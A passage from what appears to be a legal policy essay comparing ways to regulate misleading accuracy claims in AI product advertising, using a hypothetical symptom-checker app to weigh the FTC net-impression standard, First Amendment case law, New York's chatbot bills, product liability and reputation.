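A legal requirement to display the warning could even make those narrower beliefs harder to challenge. A company accused of misleading people about rare illnesses could reply that it had displayed exactly the warning the legislature chose.

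In response to this premise, companies can fairly argue that adults can be expected to follow the advice to check the AI's output that usually comes with the warning. The evidence on how often they do is weak, and the case against general warnings also relies heavily on short experiments, so the premise is less secure than its logic suggests.

### An authority can determine both the impression and the truth

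Kraft argued in 1992 that FTC commissioners could not reliably tell what an advertisement implied, and lost because its implied claims were reasonably clear. Where an implied claim is less clear, copy tests, which survey how consumers interpret an ad, can often settle the question. It may be harder to determine whether an implied claim is true for an AI product than it was for Kraft's cheese, because a model's reliability depends on the question, and the company may have replaced the model several times before a case reaches trial.

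The enforcer doesn't have to measure the model's reliability in general, though. If viewers think the app recognises rare illnesses as well as a doctor does, the company should have tested that before it ran the film. It can repeat the test for each release at little cost. Rerunning 1,000 stored cases would measure a 97% success rate to within about one percentage point. A company that can't retest every release can make a vaguer claim about accuracy or no claim at all.

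Some implied claims can't be tested because they have no true answer, and critics of the FTC's 2026 proposal were right to worry about officials trying to test them anyway. This is a good reason to apply the standard to checkable claims about performance and not to political slant.

Politics can also decide whom enforcers pursue. In October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that it had broken their consumer-protection laws by harming children and deceiving adults, while President Trump has warned states not to regulate AI (Levy, 2026, in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*). An official who dislikes a company has more discretion in a case about an implied claim than in one about a false statement, because the official chooses which implication to pursue.

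Having many enforcers protects consumers if the FTC loses interest, but it leaves companies open to harassment. A firm that the FTC ignores may still have to defend itself in eight states, which is expensive even if it wins. The best safeguard is probably to require enforcers to produce a survey for any implied claim that isn't obvious from the advertisement. That would make it harder to build a case on an official's own reading, and it would revive much of what Kraft asked for.

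### The benefits exceed the costs

The first drawback is that the standard can discourage companies from making true claims. If the symptom app's company could truthfully advertise that the app identifies 97% of common illnesses, its lawyers might still worry that viewers would think the figure covered rare ones. They might prefer "Answers you can trust", which is vaguer and less useful. It is hard to know how often this happens, because advertisements that lawyers stop are not published.

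In this case, the company could publish both figures, 97% and 30%, and have little to fear from an implied claim. The standard is a greater burden when the qualification is long or complicated, or when a small company can't afford a survey of how people read its slogan.

The second cost is warnings that put people off good answers. Suppose a warning makes some of the app's users ignore its answers, and they do so at random. The app is wrong for 635 of its 10,000 users, so for every wrong answer that someone ignores, people also ignore about 15 right ones. The warning is worthwhile only if following a wrong answer does at least 15 times as much harm as following a right one does good. In general, the harm has to exceed the good by a factor of

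share of right answers ÷ share of wrong answers.

This factor depends heavily on who sees the warning:

| Who sees the warning | Share of answers that are wrong | How many times worse a wrong answer must be |
|---|---|---|
| Users with common illnesses | 3% | 32 |
| All users | 6.35% | 15 |
| Users whose doctors can't explain their symptoms | 30% | 2.4 |

The row shows how little most users gain from a warning, though nobody can show one only to people with common illnesses. A factor of 32 is plausible for some illnesses. If ignoring the app just means seeing a doctor, a user who ignores a right answer makes an extra visit, while one who follows a wrong answer could die. Even a factor of 15 is much less plausible for a rash that will clear up anyway.

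The standard works well if it leads companies to warn the people at highest risk, but poorly if they respond by putting stronger warnings on everything, as a cautious lawyer would advise. Enforcers can encourage targeted warnings by giving companies credit for specific warnings and little or none for general ones.

### What the First Amendment allows

Even if the benefits are larger than the costs, American regulators have to work within the First Amendment, which gives advertising some protection.

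The main test comes from a dispute about electricity. In December 1973, during a fuel shortage, New York's utility regulator ordered electric companies to stop advertising that promoted the use of electricity. It extended the ban in 1977, after the shortage had eased. In *Central Hudson Gas & Electric Corporation v. Public Service Commission* (1980), the Supreme Court struck the ban down and set out four questions for judges:

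- Does the advertisement concern lawful activity, and is it free of misleading content?
- Is the government's interest substantial?
- Does the regulation directly advance that interest?
- Is the regulation no more extensive than necessary?

The net-impression standard applies at the first question. A misleading advertisement has no constitutional protection, so the government can stop it without satisfying the other three. But the Court described unprotected advertising as speech "more likely to deceive the public than to inform it", which doesn't obviously match the FTC's rule that misleading a significant minority is enough. If 20% of viewers came away from the symptom app's film with a false belief and the other 80% learned something true, the film would arguably inform more people than it deceived. A company could make a respectable argument from this, although Kraft's free speech argument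 failed.

The Court also reasoned that the government may regulate advertising partly because sellers know their products well and can judge whether their claims are accurate. AI companies often know their products less well, because a model can behave in ways its developers didn't plan. That uncertainty is a reason to test before advertising, and it doesn't strengthen a company's case for making promises it hasn't checked.

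Judges use a different test when the government requires a company to add a disclosure. Philip Zauderer, an Ohio lawyer, advertised to women injured by a contraceptive called the Dalkon Shield, telling them they would owe no legal fees if they lost. This was true, but they might still owe court costs. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel of the Supreme Court of Ohio* (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require him to disclose that. The justices thought it obvious, even without a survey, that many readers would not know the difference between fees and costs. Zauderer's statement was true but left a false impression, so the Court was in effect judging the ad's net impression, though it did not use that term.

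Under *Zauderer*, the government may require a disclosure that is "purely factual and uncontroversial", is reasonably related to a legitimate interest such as preventing deception, and isn't unduly burdensome. Most disclosure laws survive this test, but judges now apply it less often.

### How courts have treated compelled warnings since

The change began with *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018), in which the Supreme Court refused to apply the easier test to notices that California required from crisis pregnancy centres, because abortion was anything but "uncontroversial". Stenz argued in *The Demise of Zauderer* (2019) that the ruling could deprive even indisputably factual disclosures of the easier test. Lower courts had already disagreed about the meaning of "uncontroversial", as Fowler describes in *The "Uncontroversial" Controversy in Compelled Commercial Disclosures*.

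Results since then have been mixed. *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (Sokhansanj and Arnold, 2026) contrasts a 2019 ruling that upheld a city's warning about radiation from phones in trouser pockets with later rulings against cancer warnings for acrylamide and glyphosate, whose risks scientists dispute. The Fifth Circuit found the government's graphic cigarette warnings factual and uncontroversial, but later kept the rule requiring them on hold because the Food and Drug Administration had probably exceeded its authority by creating two new warnings (Law360's *5th Circ. Backs Delay Of FDA's 11-Warning Cigarette Rule*).

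Texas required some foods to carry a warning that an ingredient was "not recommended for human consumption" by authorities in Australia, Canada, the European Union or the United Kingdom. A court blocked the requirement because the state had dictated private companies' wording and probably had to meet the strictest constitutional test, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). The case is now before the Fifth Circuit, where the U.S. Chamber of Commerce has argued against the warning (*American Beverage Association v. Paxton*, 2026).

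Social media warnings raise the same question. Colorado told a federal appeals court in August 2026 that its warnings to young users were factual and based on research (MediaPost's *Colorado Battles Tech Group Over Media Warnings*, 2026). Calvert calls such warnings subjective and argues that they probably violate a company's right not to express the government's views (*The Right Not to Speak*, 2026).

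xAI has sued to stop a California law that requires AI developers to publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. But he applied the *Central Hudson* test, partly because the law wasn't about misleading advertising, and he warned that xAI had "a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits". California has since asked the Ninth Circuit to uphold his refusal (Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*).

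Sokhansanj and Arnold suggest that judges may be warier of disclosures that undercut a company's message than of those that simply explain how a product works. That would make reliability warnings harder to defend in court, because their purpose is to undercut such messages. But the disclosure requirement the Supreme Court upheld in Zauderer also undercut the advertisement it applied to. Even the judges and companies who want to narrow the easier test would keep it for disclosures that correct misleading advertising.

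An order requiring the symptom app's company to add "misses seven in ten rare illnesses" to its film would therefore be fairly defensible, because the figure is measurable and corrects an impression the company itself created. A law making every health chatbot warn that AI is dangerous to patients would have the same problems as the Texas food label. New York's vetoed notice falls in between, because "may be inaccurate" is true of every system, but companies would have had to display it whether or not they had misled anyone. The First Amendment thus gives regulators a reason to prefer correcting particular impressions over requiring the same warning from everybody.

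### Acting only against false or unproven statements

Regulators could drop the net impression standard for AI and act only when a company makes a specific claim that is false or that it can't support. Companies could predict how the rule would apply, nobody would need a consumer survey, and a partisan official would have fewer implied claims to choose from. Bilal Sayyed has proposed a partial version, in which the FTC would limit itself to verifiable facts but could still act on fine print that contradicts a headline.

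This rule would have covered nearly all the AI accuracy cases that the FTC and Texas have settled since 2024. It would not have covered California's finding on the term "Autopilot", which the judge considered ambiguous.

The rule would not apply to the symptom app, because the app's headline is vague and its film and warning are true. It would apply if the headline were "98% accurate", so the company would be better off staying vague.

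### A prescribed test and label, as for insulation

The FTC has already solved a similar problem for one product, home insulation. Insulation's *R-value* measures how well it resists the flow of heat. In the 1970s buyers had no standard figure for comparing products. The FTC's R-value rule, whose official explanation dates from 1979, sets a test method and requires sellers to disclose the result in advertising.

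The FTC based the general duty to disclose on unfairness, which is a separate part of Section 5 from deception. It explained in 1983 that buyers could not reasonably avoid a bad purchase when no standard method of measurement existed. A seller therefore has to disclose the figure even if it has misled nobody. Buyers of AI products are in much the same position, so the argument that users can't judge reliability unaided may support a labeling requirement better than a deception lawsuit.

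A label on the symptom app would show how many cases from a fixed set the app diagnosed correctly. People could compare the app with a rival before downloading either. A company that broke the labeling rule could face civil penalties for a first offence, which the FTC usually can't seek for ordinary deception.

The figure would be much less stable than an R-value. Heat resistance is a physical property of the material, and it stays nearly the same in one attic as in another. The app's score depends on which cases the regulator puts in the test:

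- If 5% of the cases are rare illnesses, the app scores 93.7% (0.95 × 97 + 0.05 × 30).
- If half of them are, it scores 63.5%.

Both scores are accurate. The label could give separate figures for common and rare illnesses, which would work well for one health app, but a general chatbot would need hundreds of lines. Companies would also train their models to do well on the official test, as they do with benchmarks, and would need a new label for every release.

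A label also wouldn't stop the company from running its film, which could still persuade people who never read the label. The FTC could instead set a test only for companies that advertise accuracy figures. That would make the figures comparable without requiring one for every chatbot, but a company could avoid the test by not giving a number.

### Denying effect to disclaimers, as in New York's S7263A

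Another approach is to stop companies from using certain disclaimers as a defence. Gonzalez, a sponsor of the vetoed notice bill, also sponsored Senate Bill S7263A, which covers chatbots that pose as licensed professionals.

The original bill would have made the owner of a chatbot liable for any "substantive response" that would be a crime if an unlicensed person gave it, and users could have sued for damages. The first Assembly version, printed in New York State Senate's *Assembly Bill A6545A* (2025), also barred "any medical or psychological advice". Notifying users that they were talking to a machine would not have protected the owner.

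A committee of the New York State Bar Association supported the bill in its *Memorandum in Support* (2026). The Business Council of New York State objected in *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026) that a chatbot's owner could face strict liability even if the chatbot disclosed that it was AI, explained that it was not a doctor and claimed no credentials. The Consumer Technology Association warned that the bill would hinder chatbots from giving people basic information (Clark, *NY Chatbot Bill Drawing Tech Resistance*, 2026). The law firm Dechert (2026) contrasted the bill's reach across many professions with laws in Nevada, Illinois and Tennessee.

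In May 2026 the Senate narrowed the bill. The amended text in New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025) would bar operators from knowingly letting a chatbot impersonate a real or fictitious licensed practitioner in a way that would be illegal for a human. Telling users they were talking to a chatbot would still be no defence. The attorney general could seek up to $15,000 a day, but the amendment removed the private right to sue. The Senate sent the bill to its Rules Committee on 5 June 2026, and LegiScan's *NY S07263* (2025) lists no later action, so it is not law. Unless both houses pass it before the session ends this month, the sponsors will have to start again.

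The amended bill wouldn't apply to the symptom app, because the app isn't presented as a licensed doctor. It would apply if the company gave the app a character called Dr. Anna who claimed to hold a New York licence, even if the app were labelled "AI". The first Assembly version would have stopped the app from answering, which would have prevented its 635 wrong answers but also its 9,365 right ones.

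The disclaimer clause denies effect to a notice that the chatbot isn't human, but it doesn't mention warnings about mistakes. If it also ignored accuracy warnings, a company would gain nothing by writing a good one. The net-impression standard seems to create a better incentive, because it gives a company credit for a warning that corrects a false belief.

### Product liability

Injured users can sometimes sue the maker of a defective product, whatever its advertisements promised. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether software counts as a product. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida, Anne Conway, refused to dismiss most of *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit by the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide after long conversations with a Character.AI chatbot. Conway held that the app could be a product under product liability law and let the negligence claim continue. Rinkerman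 (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, describes the ruling as an apparent watershed, though Conway decided only that the mother's allegations were enough for the case to go on.

Suppose the symptom app tells a user with a rare illness that she has a migraine, so she puts off treatment and suffers permanent harm. She could sue even if she had never seen the film. She would have to show that the app was defective, and its maker would point out that it is right for almost 94% of its users and that doctors miss rare illnesses too. She would also have to show that an earlier diagnosis would have helped.

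Product liability usually does little for people who suffer no physical harm. A user who bought a year's subscription because of the film but never got ill would have been misled, yet would have a weak product liability case. Product liability also applies after someone is hurt, whereas the FTC can act against a film on the day it appears. The two approaches work well together because the FTC can address the advertisement and product liability can address the injury.

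### Leaving it to reputation

A company that disappoints its customers loses them, and bad publicity can quickly push it to change its product, as Microsoft's changes to Copilot's election answers suggest. The reviews and published tests that Purnell and Thierer would rely on to inform users about a chatbot's political slant could also inform them about its accuracy.

The symptom app's reputation would suffer if it were bad at colds, but its errors on rare illnesses do less damage because few users have these illnesses and many of those who do never find out that the app was wrong. Even if every user found out and gave the app five stars for a right answer and one for a wrong one, it would average about 4.7 stars. That average would be accurate, but a person with a rare illness who relied on it would have a 70% chance of getting a wrong answer. Independent testers could publish a separate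 score for rare illnesses, but they are more likely to test ChatGPT than a small health app.

### The alternatives compared

The table applies each approach to the same facts: the vague headline, the true film, the small general warning and an app that is good at common illnesses and bad at rare ones.

| Approach | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Net impression | The film, if enough viewers think it covers rare illnesses | Errors in an app whose company implies nothing about reliability |
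| False or unproven statements only | A figure such as "98% accurate" | The headline and the film |
| Prescribed test and label | Poor results on rare illnesses, whatever the company advertises | People who watch the film and ignore the label |
| S7263A | An app that poses as a licensed doctor | This app |
| Product liability | Serious injury from a wrong answer | People misled without injury |
| Reputation | Errors that users notice | Errors on rare illnesses |

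Of the six approaches, only the net impression standard can address the film before anyone is hurt. It is less effective, though, if a rival sells the same technology as "Symptom Checker", with a plain store page and no film. Users with rare illnesses would get the same wrong answers, but the FTC would have a much weaker deception case because the company gave them little reason to expect better. The FTC could still try to prove that merely selling a symptom checker implies that it works on rare illnesses, or that failing to disclose a known weakness is unfair. A test and a label would treat both apps alike.
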